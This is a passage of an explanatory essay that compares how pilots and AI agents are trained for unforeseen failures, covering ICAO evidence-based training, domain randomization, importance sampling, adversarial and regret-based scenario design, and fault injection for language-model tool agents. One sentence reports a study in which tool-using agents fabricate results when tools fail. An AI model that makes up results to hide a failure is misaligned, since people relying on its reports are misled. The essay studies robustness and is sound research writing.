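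EBT relies on pilots' competencies to handle truly new events. ICAO wants airlines to vary their scenarios because the data showed that crews had substantial difficulty with surprises. It leaves the variation to the programme's designers, because pilots would be treated unequally if instructors invented their own surprises. For the evaluation phase, ICAO tells airlines to take any malfunctions from the manufacturer's established list and not from "unforeseen scenarios". This is fair to pilots whose jobs depend on the result, but it means the evaluation never directly tests whether a pilot can handle a malfunction that nobody foresaw, which is the ability EBT is supposed to provide.

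### Grades that depend on the instructor

An examiner can measure how far a pilot strays from an assigned altitude but has no such scale for "leadership and teamwork". If two instructors grade the same flight differently, one may send the pilot for more training while the other does not. Inconsistent grading also makes the airline's training data unreliable, and an enhanced programme uses these data to choose its topics.

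Before an airline introduces evidence-based training (EBT), ICAO requires it to train its instructors to grade consistently. Instructors must pass an assessment, take refresher training every year and be reassessed every three years. Airlines should also track how each instructor grades, but should not press individuals to change their marks.

Under the European rules, instructors record whether the pilot is competent, a numerical grade for each competency (from 1 to 5, for example), the behaviours they observed, and the threats and errors that occurred. If one instructor gives a 2 for situation awareness and another gives a 4, they can compare the behaviours they wrote down, and may find that only one of them saw the pilot miss a change of autopilot mode.

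This should make grading more consistent among instructors within an airline, but it helps less with comparisons between airlines. ICAO encourages airlines to develop their own competency frameworks, and its manual allows anything from "acceptable" or "unacceptable" to a graduated scale. A 3 at one airline may therefore mean something different at another. Instructors who grade consistently can also all make the same mistake, for instance by rewarding a captain for sounding decisive when the decision was poor.

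## The case for random variation in training artificial agents

An airline that picks its scenarios from past data can prepare pilots only for recorded problems. Engineers who train artificial agents face a similar limit, because they cannot list every way the real machine will differ from the simulated one. A real motor may respond slightly late, a joint may be stiffer than specified, and a sensor may drift. An agent trained in a single simulator can come to depend on that simulator's errors and then fail on the real machine.

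With random variation, engineers don't have to find out how the simulator differs from the real machine. If an agent has learned to handle fast and slow motors, stiff and loose joints, and good and bad sensors, the real machine will probably resemble something it has already met. Random draws also produce combinations that an expert would dismiss, as Marshall's engineers dismissed the loss of two engines. Many episodes are unremarkable, but each takes so little computing that this hardly matters.

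### From random pictures to random physics

Engineers call this method domain randomization. In an influential early test, described in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, software randomly changed the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights, the camera position and the number of irrelevant objects on the table. The images did not look like photographs, but the researchers hypothesized that with enough variety, the real world might appear to the network as "just another variation".

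On 480 real webcam images, the network's error averaged about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table. In simulation, the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the variation had narrowed the gap between simulator and reality without closing it. Other researchers had already used similar variation, with varied scenes to train a drone to avoid collisions and random friction to train a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper.

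Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary, and a distribution for each, meaning the possible values and how likely each one is. Peng and colleagues varied 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table.
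2. At the start of an episode, software draws a value for each property. Most values stay fixed until the episode ends, but some, such as sensor noise, change at every step.
3. The agent attempts the task without knowing the values.
4. The training procedure adjusts the policy as usual, and the software draws new values for the next episode.
5. When training ends, the engineers run the policy on the real machine.

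Written as a formula, the objective is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ.

Here μ is the list of drawn values, ρ is the distribution the engineers chose, and R(π, μ) is the policy's average total reward in a simulator with those values. E is the average over all draws.

Suppose a robot's motor is equally likely to be strong or weak. Policy A earns 100 points with the strong motor and none with the weak one, so it averages 50. Policy B earns 70 with the strong motor and 60 with the weak one, so it averages 65. Training to maximize the average score favors B, although A is better if the real motor is strong. If the engineers make the strong motor nine times as likely as the weak one, A averages 90 and B only 69, so training favors A. The result therefore depends on the probabilities the engineers choose as well as on the training.

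A policy with memory can partly escape this compromise. If the puck slides further than expected after the first push, the policy can push more gently next time. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) prove that under mild conditions domain randomization can succeed without any practice in the real world, and they stress the importance of memory.

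The case for random variation rests mainly on experiments, because the theoretical guarantee is limited. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound on the loss of performance grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling that number makes the bound more than eight times as large. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all the known bounds assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controls vary continuously.

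### The robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment, which was done at OpenAI. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to make a five-fingered robot hand turn them without dropping the cube.

In its earlier work, OpenAI had spent months adjusting the random ranges manually, but this time software set them. Training began in a single simulator that matched measurements of the real hand. The software repeatedly fixed one property at the edge of its current range and drew the others at random from their ranges. Once it had 240 results for that edge, it widened the range a little if the agent had averaged at least 20 goals per episode, and narrowed it if the agent had averaged 10 or fewer. The simulator became more varied only as fast as the agent could cope. By the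 end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8).

The researchers compared this with manually set ranges on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row.

| Training | Average goals reached in the simulator | Average goals reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
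| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had the same amount of training and differed only in their ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in the simulator, partly because the simulator test used those same ranges, but it did far worse on the real hand. Each real-hand figure comes from only ten trials, though, and the last policy had more computing power as well as wider ranges. Hand-set ranges can work if people keep adjusting them. An older OpenAI policy once averaged 18.8 goals, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changing the hardware.

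The Rubik's cube was much harder. Solving a fully scrambled cube required 43 successful movements in a row. The best policy averaged 26.8 and completed the sequence in two of ten trials. It relied on a cube with sensors that reported the angles of the faces, and with cameras alone it never completed the sequence in ten trials.

The researchers also tested the hand under conditions they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and poked it with a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn the cube several times, though they did not measure how well. In a more careful test in simulation, they disabled a random joint partway through a run. The policy failed much more often at first, then less often as the run continued, although it never did as well as with a working hand. Nobody adjusted the policy during the run, so it must have used its memory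 to adapt.

This is probably the best evidence that random variation can teach an agent to handle a failure that nobody scripted. But the training had varied the motors' strength and the joints' range of motion, so a dead joint may have been fairly close to conditions the agent had already encountered.

Akkaya and colleagues also wanted to cover physical effects that the simulator left out. They tried disturbing the hand with a second network trained to make the first one fail, but networks with random settings produced policies that did better in other simulated conditions. They believe the diversity of the disturbances mattered more than their strength.

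### Drones, robots and cars since 2025

Recent drone work shows both the benefit and the drawback of variation. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to race small drones through gates. They measured the properties of a drone with 3-inch propellers, then trained one network on exactly those values and others on values that varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another "general" network on ranges wide enough to include a larger drone with 5-inch propellers. Each network then flew the 3-inch drone in three real 12-second flights.

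| Variation in training | Gates passed in matching simulations | Gates passed in real flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| General | 42 | 31 |

The network trained without variation tied for the best result in simulation but soon missed a gate in reality. A little variation fixed this, and adding more mostly made the drone slower. The general network was the slowest through the gates but could also fly the larger, 5-inch drone. In simulation, the networks trained for the small drone crashed on nearly every flight of the larger one, even with 30% variation, because some of the larger drone's properties lay outside the ranges used in training. Random variation prepares a network for reality only if those ranges are wide enough to include something like it.

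Other projects use the same method in different ways:

- *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. Training with variation of up to 10% raised its average score from about 440 to 643 on 1,000 randomised test episodes. The test varied the same properties as the training, so it does not show how the drone would fly in reality.
- In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), the software gives a simulated humanoid robot a random shove every five seconds and changes the properties of its joints and surroundings at each reset.
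- *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five kinds of variation for robots that handle objects. Varying the camera position and the table height helped more than varying the lighting or background, but varying all five worked best.
- *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the idea to software agents that use tools, with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools in place of friction and sensor noise.

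The drone in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) trained under randomly varying gravity. Gravity will not change in flight, but a drone that is heavier than expected or has a weak battery will sink unless it adds thrust, just as it would under stronger gravity. The researchers could therefore prepare it for several causes of sinking by varying gravity alone. Apollo's supervisors had also picked failures for their effects.

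In driving, a system called Gigaflow combined random variation with self-play, in which the agent shares the road with copies of itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, and says that the paper's own models do not reach this level. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, with vehicles that all handled alike. The result is encouraging, but it cannot replace a record on real roads.

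### What people still have to choose

Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera by hand near the real camera's position and let it move only within a box measuring 10 by 5 by 10 cm. They did not vary the height of the table. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, found that such choices about the distribution played a major role in how well policies worked on real robots. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) observes that most of the successes had used real-world data to choose the distribution. This was still a problem in 2026, when *Point Bridge* noted that finding effective ranges often takes careful tuning and substantial human effort.

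A poor choice of what to vary can make the agent brittle. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a simulated running robot trained on random masses and frictions did worse than robots trained against adversaries, even when tested under the conditions it had trained on. With a better choice, random training produced the most robust robot.

With OpenAI's automatic method, people no longer had to set each range, but they still listed the properties to vary, measured the starting values and decided how well the agent had to perform before a range widened. They also had to build a good simulator. On a simplified cube, a more accurate model of the hand raised the average number of successful turns from 4.8 to 14.3.

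Domain randomization therefore moves human judgement to an earlier stage. An Apollo supervisor had to think of a particular failure, while an engineer using this method has to think of a property that might vary. This is easier because one property can cover many failures, but it still requires knowledge of the machine.

### How often chance produces a rare failure

If a failure has probability p in each episode and the agent trains for N episodes, it will meet the failure N × p times on average. The chance that it never does is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. For a million episodes, this gives:

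| Chance per episode | Expected occurrences | Chance of no occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about 90% |

The agent would need about 30 million episodes to have a 95% chance of meeting the rarer failure at least once. Combinations of properties quickly become very rare. If three particular properties must all fall in the top 1% of their ranges, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

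A pilot is very unlikely to meet such rare failures by chance. ICAO's model programme gives each pilot 16 hours in the simulator per year. Even if an instructor inserted 20 random failures a year for 30 years, the pilot would meet only 600, and the chance that a given 1-in-100,000 failure was among them would be about 0.6%. OpenAI's robot hand accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would take a pilot about 7 million years at 16 hours a year.

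Agents do not always need so much time. Ferede and colleagues trained each drone network for 100 million steps of 0.01 seconds, or about 278 hours of simulated flight, which is less than the 332 hours a Shuttle pilot spent in the mission simulator. But each attempt lasted at most 12 seconds, so the network made at least 83,000 attempts. Current driving simulators are much faster. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports about 3 million agent steps per second on 16 processors.

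Training on more episodes does not entirely solve the problem, because the agent is trained to maximise its average score. Suppose a failure loses the agent 10,000 points but happens once in 10 million episodes. It lowers the average by only 0.001 points, so training barely rewards the agent for preparing for it. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, go further, arguing that training on randomised environments guards only against common situations. The disabled-joint test suggests that this claim is too broad, but the arithmetic supports it when a rare failure needs a response unlike anything the agent has learned from common ones.

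### Drawing failures more often than they happen

Engineers can reply to the rarity problem by making the failure more common in the simulator. If they raise its probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, a million episodes will contain about 10,000 examples. They can then correct for the change by giving each example a weight, which is the actual probability divided by the one they used:

(1/10,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100,000.

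Statisticians call this importance sampling. *FIRE* (2022) uses it to train software that moves computing work between servers that occasionally fail.

Importance sampling is especially useful for testing. If the agent crashes in 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, the engineers can estimate that this failure will cause a crash about once in 50 million real episodes. Without importance sampling, they would need hundreds of millions of episodes for a rough estimate.

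The correction becomes unreliable when the engineers change the probabilities at many steps of an episode, because they must multiply the weights together. A hundred weights of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred weights of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so a few episodes can largely determine the result. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites work that substantially reduced this instability by weighting individual states of the system instead of whole episodes.

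Engineers have to decide whether to apply the weights during training. If they do, the objective returns to the true average, which the rare failure barely affects. If they don't, the agent learns to behave as though one flight in a hundred will go wrong. For example, a delivery drone might avoid the 10,000-point loss by always flying slowly, with a penalty of one point per flight. Flying slowly avoids an average loss of 100 points per flight at the raised probability, which easily justifies the penalty, but only 0.001 points at the true probability, which doesn't.

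Overly wide ranges can have a similar drawback. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports that a walking robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 with moderate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. It attributes such losses from wide ranges to conservative behaviour. However, an agent does not have to be cautious all the time if it can recognise a failure in time to respond. The conflict is most serious for failures that the agent must prepare for.

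Software can also learn which conditions to draw more often. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, found that drawing all values equally often could produce poor and inconsistent policies, and that concentrating on the most informative values produced better ones. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, vary the probabilities with the situation to estimate how often a system will fail. These methods are close to using a learned adversary.

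Engineers can oversample a failure only if they have thought of it, so they depend on the same kind of knowledge as a scriptwriter. To correct the results for the oversampling, they also need to estimate how often the failure really happens, and the swapped wires on Apollo 6 show how wrong such an estimate can be.

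## The case for an adversary that learns to choose the failures

Unlike oversampling, a learned adversary doesn't depend on an engineer to think of a rare failure or to estimate how often it really happens. The simulator must be able to produce the failure, but the adversary can choose it because the agent handles it badly.

A learned adversary is appealing because it can concentrate training on the situations an agent can't yet handle. If an agent already copes with 99% of the situations its simulator can produce, about 990,000 of a million random episodes would cover things it can already do. An adversary that has found the other 1% can devote most of the million episodes to it. As the agent improves, the adversary moves on to the remaining weaknesses, without anybody having to notice the improvement or rewrite a script.

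There is also a mathematical reason to expect faster learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, consider a task that the agent either solves or fails, with a probability p of solving it. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the learning signal (the average squared size of the adjustment to the policy) is roughly proportional to

p × (1 − p).

Training compares good attempts with bad ones, so it needs some of each. Multiplying the agent's success rate by its failure rate gives a rough measure of how much it can learn from a task. The product is about 0.01 for a task that the agent solves 99% of the time and 0.25, about 25 times as much, for one that it solves half the time. It is zero for a task that the agent never solves, and adversaries are prone to choosing such tasks.

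### Two policies trained in turn

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that an error in a simulator acts on a robot much like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a push against the robot's feet. A robot that can withstand any push up to a certain strength should therefore cope with many simulator errors that nobody has listed.

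They trained two policies, a protagonist that controlled the robot and an adversary that pushed it. At each time step both received the same observation and chose an action. If the protagonist earned a reward of r, the adversary earned −r. Training alternated between two stages:

1. The software held the adversary fixed and trained the protagonist against it.
2. It then held the protagonist fixed and trained the adversary to make it fail.

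The objective is to find

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν),

where μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, and R is the protagonist's average total reward. This is called a minimax objective. The worst case replaces the average that random variation maximises, so a failure counts in full however seldom it would turn up by chance.

People still chose the points where the adversary could push. The table lists these points for five simulated robots, along with the scores of the best policy from each kind of training.

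| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushed | Best score, trained without adversary | Best score, trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

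Nothing pushed the robots during these tests, but the runner and the walker still scored 7% to 8% higher after adversarial training, while the swimmer and the hopper scored about 1% lower. The adversarially trained robots also generally coped better when the researchers changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed constant in training.

The adversary's pushes made sense to a human observer. When the cart was moving fast with the pendulum upright, the adversary pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay underneath, and might run out of room. A push in the other direction would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

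However, the robots in the comparison group had trained with no disturbances. The experiment therefore shows that training against an adversary can work better than training without disturbances, but not that the adversary has to learn. Random pushes might have worked as well or better, as random disturbances did in simulation for OpenAI's robot hand.

### Searching for a broken safety rule

An adversary that only lowers the agent's score may find situations that are awkward but not dangerous. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a search for violations of a formal specification, which is a rule written in logical notation so that a computer can check it. Their rule for a car on a motorway was that it must never hit the car in front and never drive backwards. For each simulated drive, software calculated how far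 the car had been from breaking the rule. The search worked as follows:

1. Software drew a starting position, a speed and a pattern of acceleration and braking for the car in front.
2. It simulated the drive and measured how close the agent's car came to a violation.
3. It kept the few drives that came closest and drew the next batch from similar conditions.
4. After several rounds, the agent trained on the resulting scenarios.

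Measuring the distance to a violation probably helps a great deal, because the search can then count a near miss as progress. An adversary rewarded only for collisions gets nothing for a drive that avoids one by half a metre, so it has little to guide it towards the first crash.

The researchers wanted every scenario to be solvable, so the car in front had to start at least a safe distance ahead. They calculated this distance as

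(v² − u²) / 2a + v × t,

where v is the speed of the agent's car, u is the speed of the car in front, a is the hardest possible braking (10 metres per second squared) and t is the reaction time (0.3 seconds). If the agent's car is doing 30 metres per second and the other 20, the distance is (900 − 400) / 20 + 9, or 34 metres.

They trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control in three ways, then tested them on 28,037 scenarios recorded on German motorways.

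| Training | Collisions, braking assistant | Collisions, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Trained adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Search for violations | 0.015% | None |

For the braking assistant, the search reduced collisions from roughly 1,290 to about four. The comparison group had trained on other recordings from the same collection, so it had practised on the same kind of traffic as in the test. It did badly, probably because ordinary traffic contains few emergencies.

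The braking assistant's result warrants caution because the assistant lost points only for collisions and reversing, so a car that stopped would have had a perfect score. The cruise control also lost points for driving more slowly than the car in front, which makes its result more convincing, although there were far fewer collisions to prevent.

### Why the worst scenario may teach nothing

Suppose an adversary can choose among three scenarios. The table gives the best possible return (total reward in an episode), the agent's return, and the regret, which is the difference between the two returns.

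| Scenario | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary picks C, where the agent's return is lowest. C might be an aircraft that loses both engines at 50 feet. No policy can get a return above 0 there, so the agent doesn't improve and the adversary keeps choosing C. Training stalls, even though the agent still has a lot to learn about B.

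An adversary that maximises regret picks B, where the agent falls 7 points short of what is possible. If practice raises the agent's return in B to 9.5, the regret there drops to 0.5 and the adversary switches to A. It never picks C. (Random selection would spend a third of the episodes on each scenario, however well the agent was doing.)

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues observed this drift in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their minimax adversary, which laid out mazes, had an incentive to put the goal where the agent couldn't reach it. In another experiment, an adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's until it equaled the robot's. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it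 stayed for the rest of training.

Engineers can keep the adversary from making the task impossible by limiting its strength, as Pinto and colleagues did. But they have to guess a limit that still lets the adversary challenge the agent, and the right limit changes as the agent improves.

### Estimating regret with a second agent

To calculate regret, an adversary needs to know the best possible return, and usually nobody does. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, called the antagonist, which attempts the same scenarios as the protagonist. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

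1. The adversary designs a scenario, such as a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. Software takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return. This is the estimated regret.
4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase the estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If a maze has no route to the goal, both agents fail, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary earns nothing.

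The adversary also has a reason to begin with fairly easy scenarios if the agents get more reward for finishing quickly. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes and scores 0 in both, while the antagonist scores 9 in the short maze and 6 in the long one. The adversary gets more reward from the short maze, so it tends to choose the easiest scenario that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, the long one becomes the better choice, so the scenarios get harder at about the pace the protagonist learns.

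Dennis and colleagues prove that if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the largest regret produces such a policy. Suppose success earns 8 to 10 points and failure 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds wherever possible is never more than 2 points short of the best result, while one that fails in even one solvable scenario is at least 6 points short there. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the second policy, however rare the scenario in which it fails, whereas maximising the average score could easily accept it.

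They also prove that the protagonist will have a policy of this kind if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing. They do not prove that training will reach such an equilibrium.

In the experiments, agents had to navigate layouts they had not seen in training. People designed the hardest of these. The figures come from five agents per method, with ten attempts each.

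| Training | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Regret adversary (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

Random placement of blocks almost never produces a long corridor, so the randomly trained agents had almost no practice at following one. The regret adversary learned to build corridors without being given a definition of a maze. The success was modest, since even the agents trained against it failed in most of their attempts.

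### How far regret resembles the Apollo rule

The Apollo supervisors' rule that every problem had to have a solution would also have excluded scenario C, for much the same reason. But a supervisor had to judge in advance whether a solution existed. In PAIRED, a scenario gets a high score only if a second agent, the antagonist, has done better in it than the protagonist. This is stronger evidence than a supervisor's opinion, but it can still be wrong about hard scenarios. If the antagonist can't find a solution either, the adversary will drop the scenario, even if the protagonist could have learned to survive it.

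The Apollo rule also permits both A and B. It sets only a minimum requirement, so the supervisor still has to decide which permitted failure is worth an afternoon in the simulator, and can do so by ranking them by regret.

The two methods differ in which mistakes they can reveal. A supervisor can criticise a team that got a good result, whereas regret depends entirely on the score. Griffith asked why the controllers had left the lunar module powered up. If a rehearsal ended before the power ran low, that omission would not lower the score and so would produce no regret. Engineers could penalise wasted power, but only after somebody had realised that it mattered.

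A supervisor who studies his trainees adapts too. When Kranz's team became cocky about the lunar landing, its supervisor made the descents harder. In evidence-based training, the instructor uses the evaluation to decide which weak competencies to work on. People can sometimes spot a weakness before it causes a failure, as the Apollo supervisors did by listening for disagreements in planning meetings. An adversary has to produce poor results before it can find a weakness, which may take thousands of episodes. It makes up for this by trying far more scenarios than a supervisor could, including some he would consider too silly to run.

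### Instability, repetition and bad estimates

Adversarial training is harder to get working than these descriptions suggest. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, report that PAIRED often does worse than one would expect from its theory. The adversary must set more than 169 values to lay out a maze before it gets any reward, so it is hard to tell which choices were good. Both agents also keep changing, so a maze that earned the adversary a high reward earlier may now earn it little.

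In a car-racing game, regret failed to produce the steadily rising difficulty it is supposed to. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that exposed the protagonist's weaknesses, and the protagonist never recovered. The antagonist kept beating it even on simple tracks, so the adversary had no incentive to build harder ones. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple tracks that the antagonist found easy.

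Their remedy was to have the protagonist copy the antagonist as well as learn from its own attempts, because the antagonist has, by construction, already solved the scenarios in which the protagonist is failing. With changes like this, PAIRED handled unfamiliar racing tracks better than one leading alternative and did about as well as another in mazes.

Adversaries also repeat themselves. In the maze experiments, the adversary often settled on a narrow range of layouts before training was complete. An agent can learn to beat these without becoming more capable in general, just as a pilot can prepare for a leaked script. Mediratta and colleagues added a reward for variety in the adversary's choices. Another approach is to use more opponents. *COvolve* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes several changes to an environment and the software selects the one that is hardest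 for a mixture of the agent's present and past policies. An agent that learns a new skill but forgets an old one should therefore do badly. But the selection rule is still minimax, so it doesn't by itself exclude impossible environments. Dennis and colleagues tried populations of minimax adversaries and agents, and found that the agents learned to solve mazes no more complex than agents with random training did.

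Two of PAIRED's successors do without the learned adversary. Prioritized Level Replay generates scenarios at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for more practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the scenarios it has kept. These methods are easier to run because no second policy has to learn to design mazes. Their success suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing well among random scenarios, though the random generator must occasionally produce something useful.

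The estimate of regret can be too low or too high. If the antagonist gets only 2 in scenario B, where the best possible return is 10, the estimate is 2 − 3 = −1 and the adversary avoids the scenario that the agent most needs. Luck can make the estimate too high. If a coin toss decides whether an agent gets 10 or 0, then after several attempts the antagonist's best return is probably 10 and the protagonist's average is about 5. The estimated regret is about 5, although neither agent could have done better.

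Prioritized Level Replay needs no antagonist. It scores each level by the average amount by which outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. A high score suggests that the agent can still improve. Guo and colleagues do not use regret, and instead reward their task generator when the agent succeeds about half the time. The success rate is easy to measure but needs many attempts. If an agent solves one kind of task 50% of the time and another 80% of the time, then according to their theorem, about 300 attempts at each are enough to keep the chance of ranking them wrongly below 1%. Fewer may suffice in practice, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. This method would also wrongly favor the coin toss, since every agent succeeds at it half the time.

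### Training language-model agents on failures

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a shop's order database. The tools can time out, return an error or, worse, return incomplete data without warning. Agents often handle these failures badly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), four agents recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of runs with injected faults. Since 2025, researchers have trained agents on both scripted failures and failures that adapt to the agent.

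*PALADIN* (2025) takes the scripted approach, training agents on more than 50,000 simulated examples in which a tool fails and the agent recovers. This training improved recovery but somewhat reduced efficiency.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined scripted and random failures. In some episodes the agent could succeed by trying the same tool again. In others it had to switch to a different tool, and in the rest every route was blocked and it should have handed the task to someone else. A small model completed 64.3% of retail tasks it had not trained on when the tools worked, but only 20.1% when failures were injected. Training raised the score with failures to 26.4%. Giving the untrained model a running record of which failures usually clear up, and advice on how to recover, raised it to 36.9%, and combining this with training raised it to 40.8%. Performance with working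 tools stayed almost the same, at 63.9%. The model therefore improved substantially without an adversary, mostly because of the record and advice.

The blocked episodes complicate the case against scenario C. The benchmark gave no credit for stopping when a task was impossible, so the best possible return was zero and a regret adversary would have ignored those episodes. If the designers awarded 5 points for recognising that the task was impossible and asking for help, an agent that kept trying would have a regret of 5. Whether a scenario is worth practising can therefore depend on what the designers reward. This also applies to an unavoidable crash if some ways of crashing are less bad than others.

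A common worry is that training an agent to handle failures will make it worse at ordinary work. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called NoisyAgent, which adds unclear user requests and faulty tool responses to training. It makes these problems more frequent and more severe whenever the agent's success rate with them comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without them. The table shows average success on food-delivery tasks for an eight-billion-parameter model.

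| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

As feared, the agent that met noise in every training attempt lost most of the benefit of training. Mixing clean and noisy attempts avoided the problem. On retail tasks, the best ordinary training produced a success rate of 31.8% with noise and 46.5% without it. The full method raised these rates to 36.4% and 47.6%.

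The table also helps separate the value of practising with failures from that of adapting them. Adding noise of fixed difficulty to some attempts raised success with noise by 4 points, and adapting the difficulty added another 1.5. But NoisyAgent adjusts only the amount of noise and doesn't look for the problems the agent handles worst.

The task generator in *GenEnv* comes closer to a learned adversary, because training changes the generator as well as the agent. Its reward is highest when the agent solves about half of its tasks, so training does not push it toward impossible ones. Guo and colleagues report gains of up to 40.3% over other models with seven billion parameters on five benchmarks. On the one that tests whether agents call functions correctly, *GenEnv* also beat a random-environment baseline. It did better than training on a fixed set of tasks from a much stronger model, Gemini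 2.5 Pro, even when that set was 3.3 times as large.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to study an agent's mistakes and write new tasks that targeted them. If the agent kept choosing the wrong version of a product, the next tasks included several similar products. The tools worked, so the agent practised on difficult tasks rather than malfunctions. To make sure each task had a solution, the software first carried out a valid sequence of tool calls, then wrote a customer's request to match. Once the agent reliably passed one kind of task, the system gave that kind lower priority. Early in training, the agent mostly left out necessary steps. Later it took the right steps but made other mistakes, such as not asking the customer for confirmation, and the new tasks changed accordingly.

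The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning on a general set of tasks written in advance. They started from a four-billion-parameter model, both with and without prior training on 2,872 worked examples.

| Starting model | Before | After general tasks | After SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| After worked examples | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |

The general tasks made the better-prepared model worse, while the targeted tasks improved it. This fits the argument about the training budget, since a stronger agent has less to gain from tasks that ignore its remaining weaknesses. But the test was small. Chen and colleagues, whose *Bench2Robust* experiments included the same benchmark's 114 retail tasks, estimated the noise in test sets of that size or smaller at about 5 to 7 points. They also measured the original model at 56.1% on those tasks, about 10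 points lower than in the *SENTINEL* experiment, so the set-up evidently matters as much as the training. For the original model, the 5.9-point advantage of targeted over general tasks is therefore only suggestive, but the 10-point advantage for the better-prepared model is harder to dismiss.

SENTINEL can write tasks only about mistakes that the agent has already made in training. Its designers acknowledge that it may miss rare situations, and they suggest adding a few stress tests designed in advance.

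## Which method finds the failures that matter

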